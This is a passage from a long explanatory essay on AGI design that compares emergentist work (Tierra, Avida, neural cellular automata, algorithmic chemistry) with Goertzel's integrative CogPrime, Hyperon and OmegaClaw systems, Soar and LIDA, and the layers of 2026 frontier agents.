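In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, a 2018 blog post, Brooks credits the layered approach with more than 20 million robots in people's homes. He says that behaviour trees, a later development of the approach, run the characters in two-thirds of the world's video games. When people complain that he promised intelligent robots and delivered vacuum cleaners, he replies that it is a work in progress. He gives a human child 600 points for general ability, and gives each of four approaches to AI, including his own, eight or nine. The scores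 were subjective, and the one for neural networks is long out of date, but layered robots have had no comparable advance in language or reasoning.

### Programs that copy themselves

Some of the design can come from evolution. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself into free memory, and put it in a simulated computer called Tierra. Tierra divided its processing time among all the programs, occasionally flipped a bit at random, and deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up. Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants, without anyone scoring them.

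Parasites soon appeared. One type had only 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying, so it ran a neighbour's copying code. Later, some hosts became resistant, and others used the parasites' processing time for themselves. Ray had written none of these strategies. But the evolving programs often got shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy, and the smallest independent copier needed only 22 instructions. Tierra rewarded little besides copying, which doesn't require much knowledge of the world.

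In Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, a program that performs a logical operation on numbers from its environment gets extra processing time, so it can copy itself faster. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards to study how evolution reaches a difficult target. The hardest operation they rewarded compares two numbers bit by bit and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one basic logical instruction, so they had to combine several uses of it in the right order.

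The hard operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hard one. The successful programs reused parts that had first spread because they performed simpler operations. Some lineages passed through harmful mutations that later became useful.

This is good evidence that blind variation can build a complicated function without anyone specifying the steps. It is also evidence that the result depends heavily on the environment. Lenski and his colleagues never told the programs how to compare two numbers, but they supplied a series of rewarded tasks that led towards it. Nobody knows what the corresponding series would be for general intelligence.

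Artificial evolution also tends to run out of novelty. In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared Echo, John Holland's artificial ecology, with the fossil record. They found that new adaptive material kept accumulating in the fossil record but not in Echo.

### Cells that grow a picture

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which determines each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. People usually write the rule by hand and then see what it does. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues instead chose the result first, a picture such as a small lizard, and then trained a neural network to be the rule that would grow it from a single cell.

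Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three are for colour, one is for opacity, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so the cells can use them as signals. Suppose that a cell is empty and lies just to the right of the growing lizard. The three cells in the column to its left have an opacity of 1, and all its other neighbours have an opacity of 0. One update goes as follows:

1. The cell measures how opacity changes from left to right. It adds up each neighbouring column, counting the middle cell twice, subtracts the left total from the right and divides by 8. The result is (0 − 4)/8 = −0.5. The vertical change is 0, because the cells above and below match.
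2. It does the same for the other 15 numbers. With its own state, that makes 16 × 3 = 48 inputs.
3. The network, which has about 8,000 adjustable weights, turns the inputs into 16 changes. Say that the change in opacity is +0.3.
4. A random draw decides whether the cell applies its changes in this step. On average half the cells do, so the grid doesn't need a common clock.
5. If the cell updates, its opacity rises from 0 to 0.3. Cells need a neighbour with an opacity above 0.1 to stay alive, so the empty cell to its right can now start growing too.

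A rule that only spread outwards would never stop, so each cell has to use its other numbers to determine roughly where it is in the lizard. To train the cells to do this, the researchers let the pattern grow for between 64 and 96 steps, compared it with the target picture, and used gradient descent to adjust the weights that all the cells share.

The first version grew the lizard, but many patterns fell apart or kept growing if the automaton ran longer than it had in training. The researchers then used finished patterns as starting points for further training, and the patterns became stable. Some could already repair damage, though not reliably. In a third experiment, they erased patches of the patterns during training, and the resulting automata regrew the missing parts much more reliably.

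No single cell contains the image of the lizard, and no central program directs the repair. But the researchers specified the whole image in advance, so the emergence is in how the cells build it. A general intelligence would also have to produce structures that nobody had specified.

More recently, in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Pietro Miotti and colleagues replaced the network's arithmetic with learned logic gates. Their system recovered the rule of John Conway's Game of Life and learned to grow simple pictures. A rule made of logic gates is easier to inspect than one made of thousands of weights.

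In *ARC-NCA* (2025), Etienne Guichard and colleagues applied neural automata to reasoning puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the change that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The automata did about as well as the language model GPT-4.5, and sometimes better, at a fraction of the cost. That is respectable for such small systems, but GPT-4.5 solved only about a tenth of these puzzles, and later language models have done far better. The puzzles also suit automata unusually well, because both the question and the answer are grids.

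### Using trained models to search

Most rules for artificial worlds produce either unchanging patterns or noise, and researchers have traditionally found the interesting ones by trying them and watching the results. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, which first appeared in December 2024, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions, to evaluate the simulations instead. CLIP turns each image of a simulation into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The researchers can use these lists to search for a world that matches a phrase, a world whose images keep changing in new ways, or a varied collection of worlds.

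The method worked on several kinds of simulation, including flocking models and neural cellular automata. It found cellular automata similar to Conway's Game of Life that kept producing new images for longer than the original. But CLIP was trained on pictures that people had captioned, so the novelty it measures depends on what people photograph and describe. It also responds to how a simulated world looks, and a pattern can look like a swimming animal without sensing, remembering or learning anything.

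Language models can also replace random mutation. In January 2026 Kumar and colleagues described *Digital Red Queen*, in which a language model writes programs for Core War, the programming game that inspired Tierra. Each new program has to beat all the earlier ones, so the process is closer to an arms race than to a search with a fixed target. Over many rounds the programs got better at fighting human-written opponents they had not met, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing proposes the changes, so this is no longer evolution from simple parts.

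### Goertzel's chemistry of programs

Biological evolution works on organisms whose chemistry already organises itself. Walter Fontana tried to model this self-organisation in the early 1990s with what he called algorithmic chemistry. Programs meet at random, and one takes the other as its input and outputs a new program, which goes back into the mixture. For instance, a "do this twice" program could react with "add one" to produce "add two", and then react with "add two" to produce "add four".

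Programs that copy whatever they meet, including themselves, can quickly take over such a mixture. When Fontana and the biologist Leo Buss banned direct copying, groups of programs formed that kept producing one another, although no member copied itself. Cole Mathis and colleagues repeated the work with modern computers in *Self-Organization in Computation and Chemistry* (2024). Stable groups formed more often than they had expected, but, as with Brooks's behaviours, the second level was harder to reach, because the groups did not easily combine into larger ones.

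*Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, examined how self-copying programs could arise from random ones. The researchers filled a simulated soup with about 131,000 random 64-byte programs, then repeatedly joined two programs, ran them and separated them again. They did not score the programs or include one that could already copy itself. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs had taken over within 16,000 rounds. None had appeared in one minimal programming language, even though self-copying programs are possible in it. Whether copying arises therefore depends on the language.

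Goertzel thinks intelligence might evolve in a mixture of this kind. He told The Jim Rutt Show in 2022 that simulating real chemistry would probably take too much computing power. An abstract chemistry might take less, but he didn't know how much. He wanted an expressive language for the code fragments and had in mind MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. He also proposed using machine learning to speed up the evolution. With 10,000 vats of code running at once, a machine learning system could pick out the hundred most promising, empty the worst, and refill them with variations on the best.

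Jim Rutt, the host, objected that chemistry happens everywhere at once, while ordinary computers do comparatively little in parallel. Goertzel replied that a computer, unlike a chemical soup, can inspect everything in its memory and look for patterns. He conceded that nobody could calculate whether this advantage would make up for the lack of parallel hardware, and that people would have to try it.

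*ActPC-Chem* (Goertzel, 2024) gives algorithmic chemistry a goal. The fragments are weighted rewrite rules that transform incoming data and one another. The system predicts what happens next and uses its errors to adjust the weights, favouring rules that improve its predictions or help it earn rewards. Goertzel illustrates the idea with an imaginary robot bug that has to handle delayed rewards, and calls the paper exploratory and speculative. He says that small experiments in algorithmic chemistry have shown considerable self-organising power, but that nobody has run one anywhere near the scale of modern neural networks.

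Goertzel presents this system as one possible core for Hyperon, to which designers could add the reasoning method PLN and other components. That would make it much less purely emergentist, since logic would help shape the rules that reward selects. On the podcast, he still thought the integrative route was likely to succeed first, partly because it could get new ideas from an evolving mixture of code without relying on that mixture for everything.

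### Where neural networks fit

A unit in an artificial neural network is about as simple as a cell in an automaton. It sums its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. No single unit in a language model contains its grammatical ability, so it was reasonable for Goertzel's 2014 survey to class neural networks as emergentist. Brooks, though, said in 1990 that his own approach was completely unrelated to neural networks.

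These systems differ mainly in how their parts learn. In Tierra, a program succeeds or fails depending on what happens around it. In a standard neural network, gradient descent changes every weight to reduce a single error for the whole system. Other researchers treat the same networks as single-algorithm designs because their local elements are trained toward this global objective. Neural cellular automata also combine local elements with a global objective, since their cells act only on local information but follow a rule learned by comparing the whole pattern with a picture.

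Predictive coding, which Goertzel adapted for his rewrite rules, would move networks closer to emergentist designs. Each part predicts its own input and adjusts to its own errors, rather than relying on a single error signal from the network's output. The designer still chooses the parts and their connections, so how much structure the system needs at the start remains an open question.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

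"Emergence" has a second meaning in research on large language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of cases. On three-digit addition, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

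Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has five digits, that a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and that it gets credit only if all five are correct. Its score is then that chance raised to the fifth power:

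| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The first column could rise steadily as models grow, while the second stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. More than 92% of the reported cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

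This explains many jumps, but some of them still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that on some tests, even with continuous scores, models did no better than guessing until their loss, the measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain value.

*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 paper by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, suggests how both sides could be partly right. At each size, they trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, each model either learned a method that worked or didn't, with few results in between. The probability of success changed smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. This is hard to check in frontier models, which are so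 expensive that developers rarely train several otherwise identical ones.

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell raised a different problem in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In the study of complex systems, a jump in performance isn't enough to establish emergence. Researchers also have to show that the system has organised itself internally, so that a simpler, higher-level description accounts for its behaviour. This sense of emergence is much closer to the one that matters for emergentist design. On this view, emergence could occur during smooth progress and be absent from a sudden jump. The dispute over test scores still matters for how well developers can predict what the next model will do.

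### The argument from evolution

The most general argument for emergentism is that evolution has already produced human minds from simple chemistry, without a plan. If that process is physical, a computer could in principle imitate it.

In 1990, Brooks argued from the timing of evolution that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are rather simple once they are in place. In his account, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing took up most of evolution's time because they were harder to develop. He considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the decisive invention and engineers can start with them, but rejected it because robots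 that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. However, the time an ability took to appear isn't a reliable measure of its difficulty. An ability can appear late because earlier animals had no use for it, and evolution was not directed towards reasoning.

In a 2020 report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed for intelligence to evolve by adding up the operations nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^21 tiny worms were alive at any time, each performing about 10^4 operations per second, over roughly 10^16 seconds. That gives about 10^41 operations, which would take a computer performing 10^21 operations per second about three trillion years.

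Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which draws on earlier work with Carl Shulman, gives a much wider range. To repeat a billion years of neural evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The two ends differ by a factor of ten trillion, mainly because nobody knows how much detail about each neuron a simulation needs. Both estimates include only nervous systems, not the bodies, plants, weather and other surroundings that made some nervous systems more useful than others.

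Engineers might need far less computing than evolution used, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and most of the animals in Cotra's count were under little pressure to become more intelligent. A designer can reward intelligence directly, start from something more capable than a worm, and keep a good idea without waiting for it to spread through a population. In a 2021 critique of Cotra's approach, Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and argued that the amount of computing evolution used is almost no guide to what a quite different method would need. If he is right, the estimates are poor forecasts, but they still show that copying evolution literally would be unattractive.

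Evolving intelligence again could also take more resources than estimated. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if intelligence almost never evolved, any beings able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that a second attempt would succeed. Octopuses provide some evidence that the later steps probably didn't require extraordinary luck, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and they became good problem-solvers independently. But they don't show how likely the steps before that split were, such as the origin of life, or how likely human language was, which has no known parallel.

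More computing power would not remove the uncertainty about the environment. In Avida, the hard operation evolved only when simpler ones also earned a reward. An artificial world could likewise run for 10^41 operations and produce nothing intelligent if general intelligence gave its inhabitants no advantage.

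## What have CogPrime and its successors been shown to do?

Goertzel's teams have used parts of CogPrime to build virtual dogs that learned tricks, a virtual agent that answered simple questions about its surroundings, and a program that drew new conclusions from biology abstracts. Nobody has built the complete design, and no partial version has come close to general intelligence.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

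In *OpenCog Hyperon*, the 2023 paper on the redesigned software, Goertzel recalls writing self-organising pattern-recognition programs in Haskell in the early 1990s. They led to no practical applications, and he wondered whether they were too small or the approach was flawed. The same question applies to every system he has worked on since.

Webmind, Goertzel's project of the late 1990s, was supposed to run large numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the Internet, but the computers and networks of the time couldn't support it. Its successor, Novamente, had a similar philosophy but a different structure. Instead of looping through agents that each carried out several functions, as Webmind did, it looped through cognitive processes, such as reasoning and attention, that all worked on one AtomSpace. This structure suits ordinary computers better, because they keep memory separate from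 processing. Goertzel says the Novamente team published papers on individual algorithms and had some limited practical deployments, mostly in language processing and signal analysis.

In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as OpenCog, and between 2012 and 2014 Goertzel published CogPrime as a design for a mind that would run on it. A developer could use OpenCog's AtomSpace as a database and never run ECAN or MOSES, so a successful OpenCog program is not necessarily evidence for CogPrime.

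### Virtual dogs, a robot and blocks

In 2007 and 2008, the Novamente team used a program called PetBrain to control dogs in online worlds such as Second Life. Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues described the training in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents* (2008). A teacher used an avatar to demonstrate a trick such as fetch, sometimes with a second avatar playing the other role. PetBrain searched for a short program that would reproduce the demonstration, and the dog tried it out. The teacher then rewarded or corrected the attempt, and PetBrain continued searching.

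The dogs learned simple tricks in this way. They also explored on their own, and their memories of earlier events influenced what they learned and said. In his 2012 overview, Goertzel admitted that they were not nearly as intelligent as real dogs. He listed their abilities without giving success rates, so it's hard to know how reliably they learned or how much each process contributed.

Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2010), in *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, added simple English. The agent used what it could see to work out what words like "it" referred to. If someone mentions a ball and a tree and then says "bring it here", the agent can see that the ball is small enough to carry, so "it" probably means the ball. The agent could also answer simple questions about its surroundings. This connected language to perception and action,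 although perception is much easier in a virtual world.

In 2009 and 2010, the team used OpenCog to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Separate software handled the robot's low-level perception and movement and had only a very simple connection to OpenCog. Goertzel called these experiments preliminary. They showed that OpenCog could control a physical body, but they didn't test the close connection that CogPrime requires between learned perception and the AtomSpace.

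The block-building project was a more ambitious test of learning. Besides building steps, the agents were supposed to build shelters, bridge chasms and copy structures they had seen. The team used OpenCog to control characters that built things with blocks, but Goertzel's 2012 overview describes the main tasks as work in progress. Success on the harder version of the steps task, which provides no blocks, would have been the most informative result, but the team doesn't seem to have published such a result.

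### Results from single algorithms

The clearest early results come from testing CogPrime's algorithms separately. Moshe Looks, who developed MOSES, tested it on the "artificial ant" problem in his 2006 dissertation, *Competent Program Evolution*. In this standard test for methods that evolve programs, the program has to guide an ant along a winding trail of food with gaps, and the ant can sense only the square in front of it. MOSES needed about 23,000 program evaluations to find a solution, compared with about 450,000 for ordinary genetic programming.

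That is roughly a twentyfold reduction in evaluations on a publicly available problem. But this count excludes the time MOSES takes to rewrite programs and build its statistical model, and the ant problem is far smaller than the problems a general intelligence would face.

In 2006, Goertzel and several colleagues described BioLiterate, an early prototype that applied PLN to biology. Language software extracted relationships between genes, proteins and cancers from research abstracts, and PLN combined them to suggest relationships that no single abstract contained. For example, if one abstract reported that a drug raised the level of a protein and another that the protein slowed a tumour, PLN could suggest that the drug might slow the tumour. Biologists would still have to check these suggestions.

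The *Table of Contents* of the online journal DynaPsych includes an overview of the design under an earlier name, OpenCogPrime. The overview's abstract mentions virtual pets and this kind of inference, and calls the software behind them a "partial implementation". Goertzel's CV (2021) lists a project more loosely connected to CogPrime, which applied machine learning to genomic data from long-lived fruit flies for the biotechnology company Genescient. Even if the team used MOSES, the results would be evidence for one algorithm, not for the architecture.

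### Do the processes help one another?

Two small studies came closer to testing cognitive synergy. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2014), Cosmo Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues ran PLN with ECAN on two problems often used to test another probabilistic logic. PLN handled the problems adequately, but ECAN added little. The researchers suggested ECAN would be more useful if the problems included irrelevant information for it to filter out.

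In 2016 Goertzel, Misgana Belachew and colleagues reported a better result in *Controlling Combinatorial Explosion in Inference via Synergy with Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation*. ECAN directed PLN towards important Atoms. When PLN reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised the importance of the Atoms involved, which affected PLN's next inferences. PLN reached meaningful conclusions in far fewer steps than without this feedback.

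This is evidence that one CogPrime process can help another, and it partly answers the objection that nobody had compared the system with and without a connection between processes. But the researchers used a very simple reasoning problem and counted inference steps. Spreading attention also takes computing time, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean a faster system. Together, the two studies suggest that the benefit depends on the problem, but they don't show that it grows as the team adds more processes.

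In 2023, Geisweiller and Yusuf presented an agent called ROCCA (Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent), which they tested in a Minecraft environment. It looked for patterns in its own experience, turned them into rules about which actions achieve a goal in which context, and used PLN to reason with those rules. ROCCA is probably the closest published experiment to CogPrime's basic cycle of learning and action, though it ran only part of the design in one small world.

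| Work | CogPrime processes |
|---|---|
| Artificial ant, 2006 | MOSES alone |
| BioLiterate, 2006 | PLN alone, with separate language software |
| Virtual dogs, 2007–2008 | Program learning, goals and memory together |
| Nao robot, 2009–2010 | Part of OpenCog, with separate perception and movement |
| English-speaking agent, 2010 | PetBrain and language software together |
| Attention experiments, 2014 and 2016 | PLN and ECAN together |
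| ROCCA, 2023 | PLN and pattern mining together |

Nobody seems to have published a score for a combined CogPrime, Hyperon or OmegaClaw system on a widely used public benchmark. It also seems that nobody has built most of the architecture and then removed its components one at a time to see which mattered.

### Why the developers rebuilt OpenCog

By about 2020, OpenCog's developers had run into problems with scale and ease of use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected OpenCog to Torch, a software library for neural networks, to combine symbolic and neural methods. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural network software, especially when the networks ran on graphics processors. Several developers decided to start almost from scratch, and the result was Hyperon.

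Hyperon's main novelty is MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are made of Atoms. Suppose the AtomSpace contains the rule "if x is sturdy, then x will hold the agent" and the fact "staircase 1 is sturdy". A MeTTa program can search for any rule whose first half matches a known fact. It finds this pair, replaces x with "staircase 1" in the second half, and returns "staircase 1 will hold the agent". The rule is an Atom like any other, so another program can search for, inspect or replace it. Potapov argues that a library written in Python would make this much harder, because the system couldn't reason about the Python code as part of its own knowledge.

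This flexibility also makes MeTTa difficult to use. The language has no keywords for defining functions or classes, so a programmer can't easily tell what a line is supposed to do. Adam Vandervorst, one of Hyperon's developers, describes a programmer who used a comma to represent a pair. The MeTTa team later gave commas a special meaning in searches, which broke the program. Vandervorst thinks good editing tools could solve many such problems, but in 2023 the team still had to build those tools.

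The developers also needed to store much more knowledge. André Senna led the work on a distributed AtomSpace, which spreads Atoms over several machines and keeps the most relevant ones close to the program that uses them. His team ran simple algorithms on a prototype with 300 million Atoms on five servers. Senna called the response times encouraging but gave no figures. Potapov wanted Hyperon to store at least as much information as a large language model is trained on, which can mean trillions of words. Atoms and words aren't equivalent, but the prototype was still far below that target.

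The only speed figure in *OpenCog Hyperon* is for RNode, a blockchain system that the developers planned to use for running MeTTa programs. Greg Meredith, whose company was building the connection, says RNode handled about 1,000 transactions per second on each processor. Each transaction is one recorded transfer of data, and a single inference might need many, so the figure is little guide to how fast Hyperon could reason.

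In 2023 the developers had preliminary versions of MeTTa and the distributed AtomSpace. They planned to demonstrate a Minecraft assistant, a language-model memory that the system could rewrite, and a program that used PLN to estimate a person's biological age. They acknowledged that Hyperon lacked many aspects of intelligence found in an ordinary one-year-old child. The old software, now called OpenCog Classic, was still in practical use. It handled some of the meaning and memory for Grace, a robot designed for elderly care, but language models and other neural networks handled much of the processing in the robot's conversations.

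### PRIMUS and OmegaClaw

Goertzel's current design is called PRIMUS. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (December 2025) reported on his white paper about it. SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel leads, has supported much of Hyperon's development. PRIMUS keeps CogPrime's uncertain reasoning, attention economy and program evolution. It also includes predictive coding and collections of rules that rewrite one another.

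OmegaClaw, the team's working agent in 2026, connects a language model to an AtomSpace, which gives the agent a longer memory and lets programs reason about what it has stored. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the project's own description, says the agent runs continuously, manages its own goals and leaves a record of its reasoning that people can check. The central program is about 200 lines of MeTTa. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, an early August post on self-improving systems, Goertzel (2026) says that OmegaClaw is not yet an AGI.

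Impressive demonstrations are easier to build with OmegaClaw but harder to interpret, because a good language model can already plan, write code and answer questions. If OmegaClaw does these things well, PLN and the AtomSpace may have contributed very little. Goertzel says that he and other users are gradually moving control from the language model to the AtomSpace, so the model still has a large role.

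Goertzel proposes measuring what each part contributes by starting with a working group of OmegaClaw agents and adding one mechanism at a time. The team would tune the new mechanism, compare the old and new versions under the same conditions, and keep, set aside or reject the mechanism. He also wants to test mechanisms together, to separate the benefit of each one from the benefit of combining them.

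The tests would use about ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden, a software project and a virtual laboratory. Some experiments would replace part of the agent with a perfect version. For instance, if an agent keeps getting lost in the maze, researchers could give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, the problem was probably its own map rather than its planning. Researchers would also train specialised programs on each task, to check that the task isn't trivial and to give the agent a baseline to beat.

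This would be much more informative than judging the system by demonstrations. In August 2026 Goertzel said his team was already building the improvement process and trying preliminary versions, but acknowledged that it didn't yet have the set of tests. OmegaClaw's code is public, and Fetch.ai's installation guide, *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, explains how to build it, so outside researchers could run their own comparisons.

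Goertzel has also changed his position on partial systems. In 2011 he and Wigmore argued that an unfinished general intelligence might perform badly even if its design was right. He still expects sudden improvements when enough components come together, but he now thinks a good new component should help on many measures before then, even if it hurts on a few. This makes his theory easier to test, because if he adds many components and none helps, he can no longer blame the failure entirely on the missing parts.

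Goertzel and his colleagues are setting up a company, BGI Labs, to expand this work and sell products based on the same technology. He predicts a "striking explosion" in capability and use within three to twelve months. He has an interest in the company's success, so its announcements should count only as claims until someone publishes results others can check. He acknowledges that the project could stall, that the PRIMUS mechanisms might not help one another, and that the agents might still need a lot of human help.

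### How Soar and LIDA compare

Soar, another integrative architecture, has a stronger record of practical use. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999), by Randolph Jones, John Laird and colleagues, describes TacAir-Soar, its best-known application. The program flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a continuous 48-hour simulated military exercise. The simulated pilots followed complex plans, kept track of events, communicated with people and accepted new orders in flight.

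TacAir-Soar was far larger and more useful than CogPrime's virtual dogs, but it relied on thousands of handwritten rules about flying. It showed that an integrative architecture could coordinate much expert knowledge in real time, but did not show that the architecture could acquire this knowledge itself. Later Soar agents learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in English. This is better evidence of generality, although the tasks were small and a person had to explain each one.

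*In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) looks back on nearly half a century of work on Soar, its relative Sigma and other architectures. Soar's long history weakens the argument that an integrative system can show nothing useful until it is complete. It also shows that decades of steady development don't necessarily produce a general intelligence.

LIDA, an architecture from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, models human attention and memory. It adds learning to the design of IDA, an earlier program that helped the US Navy assign sailors to new jobs. IDA read sailors' emails, looked up openings in databases and negotiated with the sailors in ordinary English. Researchers have since used LIDA to reproduce the timing of simple human reactions, among other laboratory results. In *A Procedural Learning Mechanism for Novel Skill Acquisition*, D'Mello, Ramamurthy and colleagues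 proposed a way for LIDA to learn new sequences of actions, but the proposal doesn't show that a robot can learn many skills this way. The main achievements of IDA and LIDA are therefore a useful program for one job and a model of some features of human thought.

### Why has CogPrime achieved so little?

Goertzel partly blames a shortage of developers. He admits that OpenCog "pretty much failed" to attract a large community. The software was hard to use and had no simple demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and AGI was unpopular for most of the project's history. Hyperon's early developers also worked mostly among themselves. The 2023 paper mentions Hyperon's funding only in a joke.

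This explanation is partly true. A small team had to build a database, a programming language and many learning algorithms before it could properly test how they worked together. Companies that develop language models have had far more money and computing power. But lack of funds is a weaker explanation for the later years, because SingularityNET raised about $36 million in a token sale in 2017, though it spent this on a whole platform and not just on OpenCog.

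Critics can argue that the design itself is the problem. Each algorithm has its own settings and its own way of representing knowledge, and changing one may disrupt the others. If so, more programmers would produce more parts without making them fit together. Goertzel partly supports this view. In his 2026 post, he says that getting a component from a small test to practical use always takes a lot of adjustment, and that adjusting dozens of components at once becomes intractable. He proposes adding them one by one. A reader of the post doubted that this process could run largely by itself, and expected people to spend years finding and correcting the agents' mistakes.

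Supporters of deep learning have another explanation, as Potapov described it in 2023. They think a large enough neural network could learn the necessary representations and strategies from data, so nobody would need to build separate reasoning and attention systems by hand. Potapov disagreed, arguing that this would take far more data and computing power than anyone had, and that researchers had barely explored what modern symbolic systems could contribute.

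Coding agents make programming much cheaper, so they may help to settle the matter. If CogPrime mainly lacked programmers and good tools, developers should now be able to add PLN, ECAN and the other mechanisms to an agent and measure clear improvements over the language model alone. If the design is at fault, they will finish the integration sooner but see little improvement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an OmegaClaw agent scores 40 on a set of new tasks without either mechanism, 44 with PLN and 43 with ECAN. If the two gains added up, the agent would score 47 with both. A score of 55 would mean that combining them added another 8 points, while a score of 45 would mean that they interfered with each other. Researchers would have to repeat the test many times, with the same language model and computing budget, to check that the difference wasn't due to chance.

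They would also need to repeat it with a larger AtomSpace and more mechanisms, and record how many hours people spent on adjustments. Goertzel's explanation would be much more plausible if the benefit persisted and the hours stayed manageable. If each new mechanism took longer to fit than the last, the critics would have the stronger argument. A second team could spend the same budget improving only the language model and its ordinary tools. If that team did as well, a shortage of money would not explain CogPrime's record, even if PLN and ECAN did help each other.

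## Are today's leading AI systems built on one algorithm or several?

OmegaClaw gets many of its abilities from a language model, and one core training method produces such models. But the agents that AI companies sell in 2026 are more than language models, because they also run code, search the web, save notes, divide work among copies of themselves and test the results. To classify such an agent, it helps to distinguish the layers that are separate algorithms from those that run the same trained network again.

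### The layers of a frontier agent

| Layer | What happens | Separate algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gradient descent trains a network to predict text | This is the core algorithm |
| Reinforcement learning | The network attempts tasks, and training favours the attempts that score well | A new objective, but the same network and still gradient descent |
| Reasoning at run time | The network writes out intermediate steps before it answers | No, the same network runs for longer |
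| Tools | Other programs search, calculate or run code | Yes, though the network decides when to use them |
| Stored memory | The agent saves notes and finds them again later | Partly: ordinary software stores and searches, but the network writes and reads |
| Parallel agents | Several copies work on parts of a task | Mostly no: one network with different instructions, plus scheduling software |
| Outside checkers | Compilers, tests and proof checkers accept or reject the work | Yes, unless the checker is another language model |

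OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, combines years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model do what people intend. All of this training adjusts the weights of a network. In a simplified version of the reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published, the network attempts a problem eight times and a grader marks each attempt 1 or 0. If two attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right attempt a score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and gradient descent uses these scores to make the network more likely to write text like the right attempts. The network doesn't need a correct solution to imitate. Pretraining instead teaches the network to predict text, but both methods change the same weights, so the finished network has no separate parts for pretraining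 and reinforcement learning that could exchange work.

Reasoning at run time does not change a network's weights. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps before it produces its next piece of text. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input to another pass through all its layers.

Parallel copies of a network can also outperform a single copy, but they aren't the varied processes that Goertzel has in mind. If each of five copies answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. Copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, though, or in Goertzel's terms to get stuck in the same places, so the real gain is usually smaller.

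A compiler has different weaknesses from the network. It can't write a program, but it reliably detects a missing bracket. Tools and outside checkers are therefore the layers that most resemble an integrative design.

### Why a mixture of experts is not CogPrime

Many large models use a "mixture of experts", which sounds like a team of specialised algorithms. In such a model, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. If the router picks experts 3 and 8 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output for an input x is:

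output = 0.7 · E₃(x) + 0.3 · E₈(x)

Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight subnetworks, called experts, in each of its mixture-of-experts layers. It runs only two of them at a time, which saves computing. The model has about 47 billion weights in total but uses only about 13 billion for each token (a word or part of a word).

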